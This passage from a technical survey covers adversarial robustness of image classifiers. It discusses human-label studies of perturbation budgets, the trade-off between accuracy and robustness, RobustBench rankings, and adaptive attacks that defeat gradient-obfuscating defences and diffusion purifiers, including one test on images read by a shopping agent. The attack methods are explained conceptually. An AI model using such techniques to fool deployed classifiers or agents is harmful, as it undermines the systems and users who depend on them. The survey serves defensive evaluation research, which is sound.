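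The agreement between 89.8% and 90.5% is suggestive but looser than it looks. Another version of the formula gives $E = 0.52$, which the same line converts to 86.8%, and both predictions extrapolate far beyond any network the researchers trained. The human study also had only three raters, all members of the team, and the researchers call the number of raters a limitation.

The count of 727 could be too high or too low. It could be too high because some of these images were probably hard before the attack. The 2,629 include all of the roughly 630 test images that the network misclassified without any alteration. The human raters were 25 percentage points more accurate on the clean versions than on the attacked ones, which puts their accuracy on clean images at about 89%, so they would have made some errors anyway. The count could be too low because AutoAttack was designed to fool the network,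 not the raters. Someone who sets out to change what people see can find many more label changes, as the MNIST digits altered by hand showed. The study therefore establishes that the assumption sometimes fails at 8/255, but gives only a rough idea of how often.

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) gives an anecdote that supports the same conclusion. An attack within 8/255 made his defended model classify a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. When he showed the two perturbed images to a lecture audience with a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong answers as the model. Two images are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that such cases aren't limited to one research team's raters.

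### What people see in larger photographs

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran a much larger experiment with ImageNet photographs. They altered the images by attacking either an ordinary network or one trained against L2 changes of up to 3. They then showed each image to people for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The experiment had 119 participants.

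At an L2 budget of 30, attacks on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, while attacks on the adversarially trained network made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original category. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The effect was much the same for viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so the short viewing time doesn't seem to explain it.

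A budget of 30 is ten times the network's training budget. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, it changes each value by about 20 levels, compared with about 2 for a budget of 3. With the most effective network, the share of people who chose the attacker's target passed 10% only at a budget of about 9. Two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart, so the experiment shows that much smaller perturbations can change the label than most people had assumed, though it doesn't show that such changes are common within a budget of 3.

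*L-WISE* (2024) used the same method to help human learners, making small changes to images that strengthened the correct category. Even changes meant to help can add something that wasn't there. In one picture, the outline of a whole extra antelope appeared in the foreground.

Smaller changes have a weaker effect. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) altered photographs by 2 to 16 levels per value. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. People chose the copy that the attack had pushed towards "cat" a few percentage points more often than chance. The attack influenced their choices without changing the label, since people would still have called both copies of an omelette photograph an omelette.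 Even at 32 levels and with unlimited time, people who had to tell cats from dogs misclassified 13.5% of attacked images, compared with 8.9% when the researchers flipped the same perturbation before adding it.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give a reason for caution about replacing human labellers with adversarially trained networks, even though Gaziv and colleagues' results might suggest that such networks respond to images roughly as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The classifiers predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8%.

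The chance-level result is less damning than it sounds, because the average over the four classifiers has to be 50%. When two classifiers give opposite answers to a question with two options, every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. The informative result is that no classifier did clearly better than the others. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust networks therefore match people's judgement about unusual images to some extent, but not enough to replace it. The pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so the study doesn't measure how often labels change inside a ball.

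### Are these images a problem for ordinary budgets?

Defenders of the ball can accept these results and still say that researchers should choose a sensible budget. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) make this case for CIFAR-10 in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They hold that changes within 8/255 are imperceptible and keep the true label, that changes at 16/255 partly alter some images, and that changes at 32/255 often alter the label outright. They see no practical use in robustness at 32/255. They base these judgements on example images rather than a count of human labels, and Bartoldson and colleagues' later figures suggest that the claim about 8/255 is a little too strong.

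Addepalli and colleagues also point out that the effect on the image depends on the attack. At 16/255, a gradient attack on an adversarially trained network can make a frog look partly like a deer, while attacks that use random search, or that target an ordinary network, tend to leave the frog recognisable. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found a related difference between the two kinds of network. They searched around CIFAR-10 images for many perpendicular directions in which a small change flips the network's answer, and ranked them from the closest. The changes became noticeable from about the 20th direction for an adversarially trained network, but only beyond the 50th for an ordinary one.

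Invalid images hardly affect the scores of weak models, because an attack on a weak model soon finds a perturbation that causes an error but looks like faint noise, and the original label is still correct. As a model improves, the attack has to make changes that resemble another class, and more of the remaining errors are invalid. The usual score is therefore least trustworthy for the best models. For the model of Bartoldson and colleagues, 28% of the remaining errors were invalid.

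A certificate applies to every picture in the ball, so it doesn't matter whether the relabelled picture came from an attack on a robust network, an attack on an ordinary one or a person with an image editor.

Addepalli and colleagues' solution is to train the model differently on the two kinds of image. The model must keep its answer under changes that should preserve the label, which they produce by penalising LPIPS distance. For stronger gradient attacks, the target is a mixture of the model's predictions on the original image and on an even more heavily altered copy. Like SCORE, this lets the model's answer change with the image. But it uses the model's own prediction in place of a human label, which is hard to defend given Reznik and colleagues' results.

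Choosing a smaller budget makes the assumption safer, but it may not prevent excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on digits that people had relabelled. The networks agreed with people less often as the training budget rose, and even those trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended network. Training also made networks invariant to perturbations larger than those it protected against. A network trained at 0.3 kept 92% accuracy under attack at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4. One trained at 0.2 was more likely than an undefended network to miss label changes caused by perturbations of 0.3 or more.

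This shows that training for stability under harmless changes can also make a network insensitive to larger, meaningful ones. It doesn't show that labels change inside the smaller balls, because the altered digits in the test were well outside them. It is uncertain how far the result applies to photographs, because MNIST networks can become robust by ignoring faint strokes, which has no obvious counterpart in colour photographs.

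### Where the assumption holds

| Data | Budget | What people's labels show |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.3 | New label for about a quarter of digits altered by hand |
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.4 | New label for nearly nine in ten digits altered by hand |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | Label lost on about 7% of test images under attack on a very robust network |
| ImageNet | L2, 3 | Attacker's target chosen less than 10% of the time |
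| ImageNet | L2, 30 | Original label lost in about 90% of answers |

For MNIST, the assumption that small perturbations leave the true label unchanged is false at a perturbation size of 0.4 and doubtful at 0.3. The distance of 0.76 to the nearest different digit in Goodfellow's 2014 example is a poor guide to how large a perturbation can be without changing the label, because people can read a picture as a different digit even when the change is much smaller than the distance to any such digit in the dataset.

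For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the assumption is a good approximation for most images. It is accurate enough to compare a model that scores 50% with one that scores 60%, but a difference of a few points near 90% would mean very little. It doesn't extend to much larger budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite Sharif and colleagues (2018), who reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10 with changes of 25/255. They also cite Co and colleagues (2018), who made a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class, with a change of 16/255.

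It is much safer to assume that the true label stays the same under the small budgets used in certification research, such as an L2 budget of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, because they are far below any size at which these studies found people changing their labels. But certificates for such small budgets also rule out fewer adversarial examples.

Anyone who sets a new perturbation budget can use a modest number of human labels to check whether it leaves the true label unchanged. For *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos, three annotators independently examined 200 videos with adversarial noise, without seeing the expected answers. By majority vote, the right answer stayed the same in 99.5% of cases. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results suggest that such a check should also include attacks on the most robust model available and deliberate attempts to change the true label.

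## Is the loss of ordinary accuracy unavoidable?

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Most robust models lose clean accuracy in this way. If the loss is inherent in the data, a better algorithm won't remove it, and a defender can only decide how much accuracy to give up. If it comes from the definition of robustness or from poor training methods, researchers may be able to eliminate it.

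### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument that the cost is inherent comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, $x_1$, usually equals the label, and $d$ other features are noise that leans slightly towards it:

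$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$ is a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

When $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean 0.03 on the label's side of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable feature.

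An L-infinity attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature by that amount against the label. This puts the weak features' average 0.03 on the wrong side of zero, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses this average falls to 0.1%. The same attacker can't turn $x_1$ from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ keeps its 95% accuracy.

Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help much. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

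$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

which is $19\delta$ when $p = 0.95$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore keeps at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% keeps at most 76%.

In 10,000 inputs, $x_1$ contradicts the label about 500 times. A classifier that is 99% accurate makes at most 100 errors, so it must predict from the weak features instead of $x_1$ on at least 400 of those 500 inputs. The attacker can reverse the weak features of the other 9,500 inputs, which makes them indistinguishable from the 500. The classifier then predicts from the reversed features at least 80% of the time, so it is wrong on at least 7,600 of the 9,500. The attacker can also make the 500 look like typical members of the opposite class, which leaves at most 1,900 correct answers in total, an accuracy of 19% under attack.

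### The assumption behind the conflict

The result depends on $p$ being less than 1. If $x_1$ always equalled the label, a classifier that used only $x_1$ would be perfect with or without an attacker. When $x_1$ is wrong, no other robust feature can correct it, so the last five points of accuracy have to come from features that an attacker can reverse. More training data would not help, because even a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution would use those features.

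Mangal and colleagues object that the two classes overlap. A bell curve has no end, so the same input can occur with either label, and they doubt that anyone would expect robustness on such data. But overlap alone doesn't create a conflict. Suggala and colleagues drew inputs from two squares separated by a gap of 2, and gave 30% of the inputs in each square the other square's usual label. The best possible classifier is wrong 30% of the time, and its boundary can run through the middle of the gap. When they trained linear classifiers for robustness, the ordinary error stayed at 30% for every budget up to 1, the distance from that boundary to either square. It rose only when the budget was larger and robustness had a large enough weight.

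Whether the loss is unavoidable therefore depends on whether the best available answer changes within the attacker's reach. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, it changes within 0.06 of nearly every input. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in stripes as wide as the attacker's budget, and the true label alternates from stripe to stripe. The correct classifier has an ordinary error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% for both.

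The conflict in the striped example comes from the definition, because the correct classifier makes no errors if each altered input is judged by its own true label. SCORE removes a similar conflict for label probabilities. One could treat the task of Tsipras and colleagues the same way, by defining the true label of an altered input as the best classifier's answer. That definition is harder to accept for photographs. If an attacker reverses thousands of faint statistical cues in a picture of a cat, the best statistical guess may become "dog", but people still see a cat.

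Tsipras and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in real data. Linear classifiers trained on only the MNIST pixels most closely related to the label were fairly robust without adversarial training. Adding pixels less closely related to the label raised accuracy and lowered robustness. An obvious objection to any claim that accuracy and robustness can't coexist is that people have both. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore.

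### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real images with different labels are close enough together to force a conflict between accuracy and robustness. For each image, they measured the L-infinity distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances in each dataset, with pixel values from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

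| Data | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Twice the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

Every distance in the table is more than twice the budget, so the balls around differently labelled images don't overlap. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of images with different labels differs by 54 levels in some colour value, and 16 would be enough to prevent overlap. However, Yang and colleagues excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

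They then proved that separated classes always permit a perfect classifier, which assigns each input to the nearest class. Suppose differently labelled inputs are at least $2r$ apart. An input then starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the others. A change of up to $r$ leaves it at most $r$ from its own class and at least $r$ from the others, so no other class becomes nearer.

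This classifier gives the original label everywhere in the ball, whether or not people would agree. The distances cover only pictures in the dataset, but an attacker can make new ones. In MNIST, digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, which is more than twice the budget of 0.3. Yet when a researcher altered digits by hand within that budget, people gave new labels to about a quarter of them.

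Separation in a sample is also weak evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on new images. If someone draws 60,000 inputs from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above, then almost certainly every pair will differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 noisy features, over 60 times the attacker's budget. The sample would look extremely well separated, although no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new inputs from the same source. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect results on the underlying distribution. Their conclusion that the conflict is "not intrinsic" is therefore too strong, but they show that nothing in these datasets makes it inevitable.

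### Robust on the training images only

A robust and accurate classifier may exist, but training might fail to find it. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% accuracy under PGD on its training images, but 83.5% and 43.5% on test images. The network could therefore be both accurate and robust on the images it was trained on, but this did not generalize to new ones.

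One attempt to narrow the gap used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where the best robust network in this test was still more than seven points below the ordinary one in clean accuracy.

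A single change that improves both ordinary and robust accuracy is good evidence that some of the loss was avoidable. A 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues on images near the decision boundary supports the same conclusion. Some earlier methods had given such images more weight in training, while others had given them less.

The gap in accuracy between training and test images is weaker evidence, because a large enough network could also memorise a sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues and then fail on new inputs. More data could help distinguish the two explanations, because it should improve accuracy if training has been short of examples, but not once a model has reached a limit set by the distribution.

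### TRADES as a dial

Whatever the cause, a developer can choose how much accuracy to exchange for robustness. Zhang and colleagues start by splitting the robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{ordinary}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly but would misclassify after some permitted change. The CIFAR-10 model that led RobustBench in April 2026 had an ordinary error of 6.3% and a boundary error of 20.0%.

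Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),\, y\big) + w \max_{x'\in B(x)} L\big(f(x),\, f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards the right answer on the unaltered image. The second penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the original and on the worst nearby image, and the weight $w$ (which they write as $1/\lambda$) sets the balance. Since the second term doesn't use the label, training can also draw on unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

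| Weight $w$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each further point of robust accuracy requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. Between weights of 0.1 and 1, robust accuracy rose about four points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Between 1 and 5, it rose only about one point. On MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range of weights, probably because the task is easier.

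The table covers only one network and one training set, so it doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable in general. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES with a weight of 5 to train a much larger network, which has higher ordinary and robust accuracy than any row in the table.

### The gap in current models

Papers on robust models usually don't report the accuracy of a comparable undefended model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboards. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lose on average.

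| Test | All models, against the best undefended model | Ten most robust, against the best undefended model | All models, against a similar architecture | Exact architecture matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 12.0 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 29.5 | 21.2 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 17.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

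Comparing models of the same architecture removes roughly half of the apparent loss of ordinary accuracy, because robustness researchers often use designs that are no longer the most accurate. No robust model beat its matched baseline by more than 0.4 points.

The matching is imperfect. Bunzel had to use a related architecture for 94 of the 184 matches, and took the baselines from published work instead of training them under the same conditions. Some robust models used millions of synthetic images that their baselines did not have. The matched figures may therefore understate how much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy when everything else is equal.

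The gap in ordinary accuracy has narrowed since 2020, when the average new robust model was 15 points behind the best undefended one on CIFAR-10 and 30 points behind on ImageNet. By 2024 the gap was 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, it had been only 6 points in 2018, before undefended models improved. The comparison includes no robust models from after 2024.

### More data and larger networks

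Entries on RobustBench suggest that data and scale have improved ordinary and robust accuracy at once. The networks below are all WideResNets, whose names give their depth and width.

| Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28-10 (2022) | 1 million | 88.61% | 61.04% |
| 28-10 (2023) | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 70-16 (2023) | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
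| 94-16 (2024) | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Training methods changed too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of data. But robustness and clean accuracy both rose, so at least part of the earlier loss of clean accuracy came from too little data, too small a network or inferior training. If these models had already reached a limit like the one in Tsipras and colleagues' task, greater robustness would have lowered clean accuracy.

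Clean accuracy is now rising slowly. Between the last two rows, six times as many images and a larger network added 0.4 points to clean accuracy and 3.0 to robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that extra data is less useful when the synthetic images are poor. With good images, the most efficient way to use more computing power is to enlarge the network and the dataset at similar rates. They predict a ceiling near 90% for robust accuracy, and people seem to have a similar one, but this doesn't establish a limit on clean accuracy.

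Larger ordinary datasets are not a substitute for robust training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. These attacks were much weaker than a worst-case search because they did not use the models' gradients and included random changes and natural corruptions.

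Another way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy is to combine an accurate network with a robust one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method on RobustBench, does this and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Compared with the 2023 WideResNet-70-16 in the table, it gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy.

Making a model robust at the standard perturbation budgets still lowers its ordinary accuracy on photographs, though nobody has proved that it must. The evidence suggests that most of the past loss was avoidable, but a few percentage points may depend on features that no robust model can use.

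### When a robust model is worth its cost

A defender choosing a model today has to accept that robust models are less accurate on ordinary inputs. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will encounter ordinary street signs far more often than adversarial ones, so its designers may prefer the more accurate model. They can calculate when to do so using Goodfellow's weighted average of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack.

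Take an undefended CIFAR-10 model with 99.44% clean accuracy and none under attack, and the robust model with 93.68% and 73.71%. The 99.44% is a reference level in Bunzel's charts for the ten most accurate models, although the tables put their median at 99.28%. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from attackers who stay within the ball, the robust model has higher overall accuracy when

$$73.71\,q > (99.44 - 93.68)(1-q)$$

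This holds when $q$ is above 7.2%. At 1%, the undefended model is right on 98.4% of all inputs and the robust one on 93.5%. At 20%, the undefended model is right on 79.6% and the robust one on 89.7%. Using 99.28% as the baseline for ordinary accuracy hardly changes the threshold, but using the 94.78% of RobustBench's own undefended model lowers it to 1.5%.

The attack rate at which a defender would switch models also depends on which models are available. MixedNUTS beats the undefended model once more than 5.7% of inputs are attacked, and the more robust model beats MixedNUTS only above 27%. A defender who could use any of the three would therefore switch at 5.7% and again at 27%, but not at 7.2%.

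Errors also differ in cost, and attackers may leave the ball. Let $k$ be the cost of an error on an attacked input divided by the cost of an error on an ordinary one, and let $s$ be the share of attacks that stay within the ball. If both models fail on all other attacks, the break-even share is

$$q^* = \frac{5.76}{5.76 + 73.71\,k\,s}$$

| Situation | $k$ | $s$ | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
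| Equal costs, every attack in the ball | 1 | 1 | 7.2% |
| Missed attack ten times as costly | 10 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Ordinary error ten times as costly | 0.1 | 1 | 44% |
| Half of attacks in the ball | 1 | 0.5 | 14% |
| One attack in ten in the ball | 1 | 0.1 | 44% |
| No attack in the ball | 1 | 0 | Never |

A malware detector might resemble the second row, since one missed program can do great damage, and a spam filter might resemble the third. The last row understates the robust model's value if robustness partly transfers to attacks outside the ball. If the model gained 20 points on those attacks, it would be worthwhile once attacks made up 22% of inputs.

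Neither $q$ nor $s$ is fixed, because attackers respond to the defence. If small perturbations stop working, attackers can switch to larger changes, which lowers $s$ and raises the break-even share. They can also submit unaltered images and wait for a mistake. The robust model misclassifies about one in 16 ordinary test images, compared with about one in 180 for the undefended model.

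## How the choice of target changes which defences look successful

A defence can fall in a ranking because the target has changed, for instance from accuracy on attacked photographs to accuracy on foggy ones, in which case both rankings can be right. It can also fall because someone finds a better attack that obeys the same rules, which means the old ranking was wrong. RobustBench has examples of both.

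### Adversarial training and data augmentation

In April 2026, adversarially trained networks held the top places on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for the standard L-infinity budget. Bartoldson and colleagues' model led with 73.71% robust accuracy. An entry that added MeanSparse to this model had seemed to beat it, scoring 75.28% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse adds a step to a finished network that suppresses small deviations of internal features from their averages. A version of PGD that accounted for this step cut the score to 73.10%, less than the model had scored without MeanSparse. MeanSparse also appeared to raise a 2023 network's score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the better attack reduced it to 68.94%.

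Accuracy under attack fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, for a 2021 defence that adds a differential-equation layer to an existing network, when evaluators attacked the original network and tested the defended one on the altered images. The original network scores 66.56%, so the added layer had not helped either. In all three cases, the attack improved while the permitted changes and the labels stayed the same.

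RobustBench also ranks models on natural corruptions such as fog, blur and noise, and different methods lead that list. Most of these methods use data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of each image. The table combines L-infinity scores from April 2026 with corruption scores from August 2025.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 8/255 | Natural corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
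| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% | 73.46% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 85.29% | 57.14% | 76.37% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity, extra data | 92.23% | 66.56% | 82.82% |
| Adversarial, L2, extra data | 95.74% | Not listed | 88.23% |
| AugMix (augmentation) | 95.83% | Not listed | 89.09% |
| NoisyMix (augmentation and noise) | 96.73% | Not listed | 92.78% |

NoisyMix shares first place with an ensemble of compressed networks. Adversarial training against L-infinity changes also helps with corruptions, but the better of the two L-infinity networks scores ten points lower than NoisyMix. The augmentation methods have no L-infinity scores on the list, but they would probably do badly, since the *PRBench* network trained on random changes had zero accuracy under AutoAttack.

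The ranking of the two networks reverses because the target changes. A corruption score is an average over a fixed set of altered images, so a failed attack can't inflate it. The augmented network is the better choice for a hospital worried about blurred scans, but a platform whose users can edit every pixel should prefer the adversarially trained one.

### Defences that obstruct the attack

A defence can also look robust because its gradients give attacks such as PGD no usable direction, as happened with Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens and an attack technique to overcome each.

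Compressing an image or rounding its values breaks the gradient, because a tiny change to the input usually changes nothing in the output. But if the processed image $g(x)$ still looks much like $x$, the attacker can run the defence as usual and pretend that $g$ does nothing only when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Defences that make random changes give a different gradient every time, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Defences that run a long loop before classifying can make the gradient vanish or explode. Against these, the attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

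Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven obstructed gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits set in each defence's own paper. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy when tested without added adversarial training. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, kept 47%.

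Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of obstruction:

- one-step attacks succeed more often than many-step attacks;
- attackers who can't see inside the model do better than attackers who can;
- an unlimited budget still leaves some accuracy;
- random guessing finds errors that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget doesn't lead to more successes.

Each sign is a case of an attacker gaining power and doing no better. With $\mathcal{A}$ again standing for the set of strategies open to the attacker, a more powerful attacker has a larger set $\mathcal{A}'$ that contains $\mathcal{A}$, and

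$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}'} \text{accuracy}(a) \;\leq\; \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \text{accuracy}(a)$$

True robust accuracy can't rise when the attacker gains knowledge, time or budget. If the measured score rises under the supposedly stronger attack, that attack missed errors that the weaker one found.

*Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a defended model had 69% accuracy under one attack with a budget of 8/255, which was higher than its accuracy without any attack. A different attack had left it with 42.15% accuracy using half that budget. The researchers rightly concluded that the first attack, which was their own, had failed to get useful gradients.

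Athalye and colleagues warned that the checklist's signs of gradient obfuscation may not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. They argue that a defence which adds noise inside the network can show none of the signs and still owe its score to gradient obfuscation.

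### Purification

A purifier cleans each input before the classifier receives it. The purifiers that need the least computation compress the image as a JPEG or add a little noise to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested both on web-shop pages that an AI agent reads as images. Accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with noise when the attacker didn't know about the defence, but fell to 8.3% and 12.1% when the attacker did. The test used only 60 pages, but the drop is too large to be chance. Both pairs of figures can be right because the target includes what the attacker knows. An operator who relies on the higher figures has to keep the defence secret.

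Diffusion purifiers add noise and remove it in many steps, using the same kind of diffusion model as the best smoothing methods. DiffPure, the best-known purifier, has a published score of 71.29% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) still use that score for comparison in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Lee and Kim (2023) had already questioned such scores in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, because researchers had often designed the usual attacks for adversarially trained networks.

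The shortcut that works against JPEG is unsuited to diffusion purifiers because it assumes that the purifier barely changes the image, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion models noticeably redraw even clean images. The attacker therefore needs the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which takes more memory than most computers have. *ADBM* (2024) reduced the memory needed by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and averaged over many random draws. In its tests, DiffPure had 90.5% clean accuracy but only 45.8% robust accuracy. The classifier may not have been the same as in the original test, but most of the drop in robust accuracy since then probably comes from the better attack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) likewise cites several studies in which AutoAttack overstated the robustness of diffusion purifiers. At 45.8%,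 DiffPure does about as well as the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, which scores 44.04% on RobustBench.

Two other results look similar but involve a different target. The usual rules let the attacker know how a defence draws its random numbers but not which numbers it will draw. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the numbers as well, and found that diffusion purifiers had relied on randomness to resist attacks and removed little of the perturbation. DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and colleagues published in 2025, makes smooth, large-scale changes and limits them by LPIPS or similar distances instead of a pixel budget. In tests reported in *TARO* (2026), two standard purifiers had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack. The 46% figure corrects the earlier 71%, but the 0% figure measures robustness under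 a different threat model.

### The 76.63% result

In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, three points above the RobustBench leader, without adversarial training or purification. Their network builds on the design in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024). Its units are rotating vectors that start in random directions and pull their neighbours into alignment, so a disturbance to a few units need not spread. Before training on labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another.

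The main test used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which keeps only two of the usual four attacks, both based on gradients, and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. Habibi and colleagues then ran further checks, which gave the expected results. Longer PGD attacks lowered accuracy slightly more than shorter ones, and a random search without gradients was weaker than the gradient attacks, leaving accuracy at 81.81%.

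In another check, the researchers attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with PGD and showed the resulting images to their network, which classified only 70.59% of them correctly. The attack used no information about their network, yet it did more damage than attacks with full access, which is the second sign on Athalye and colleagues' list. An attacker who used both methods would do at least as well, so the network's true robust accuracy can't be much above 70.59%, and the network doesn't beat the 73.71% model. Habibi and colleagues accept that 76.63% is not a worst-case figure and that stronger attacks may lower it.

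The paper's own comparisons suggest that the excess comes from the predictive pretraining. Without it, the network scored 64.98% under AutoAttack and 67.05% on the borrowed images, which is the expected order because AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. Pretraining added 11.7 points to the AutoAttack score but only 3.5 points to the other, so much of the apparent gain appears only under attacks that depend on the network's own gradients. Randomness doesn't seem to be the cause, because a version with fixed starting directions scored 76.81%.

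The result is also fragile. Two runs listed with identical settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%, perhaps because some unlisted setting differed. Giving each arrow four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy from 86.81% to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional arrows are so tightly coupled that an attack can't shift single features on their own. Gradients may instead be more useful to the attacker in four dimensions. Testing both versions on adversarial images made for other models would help decide between these explanations.

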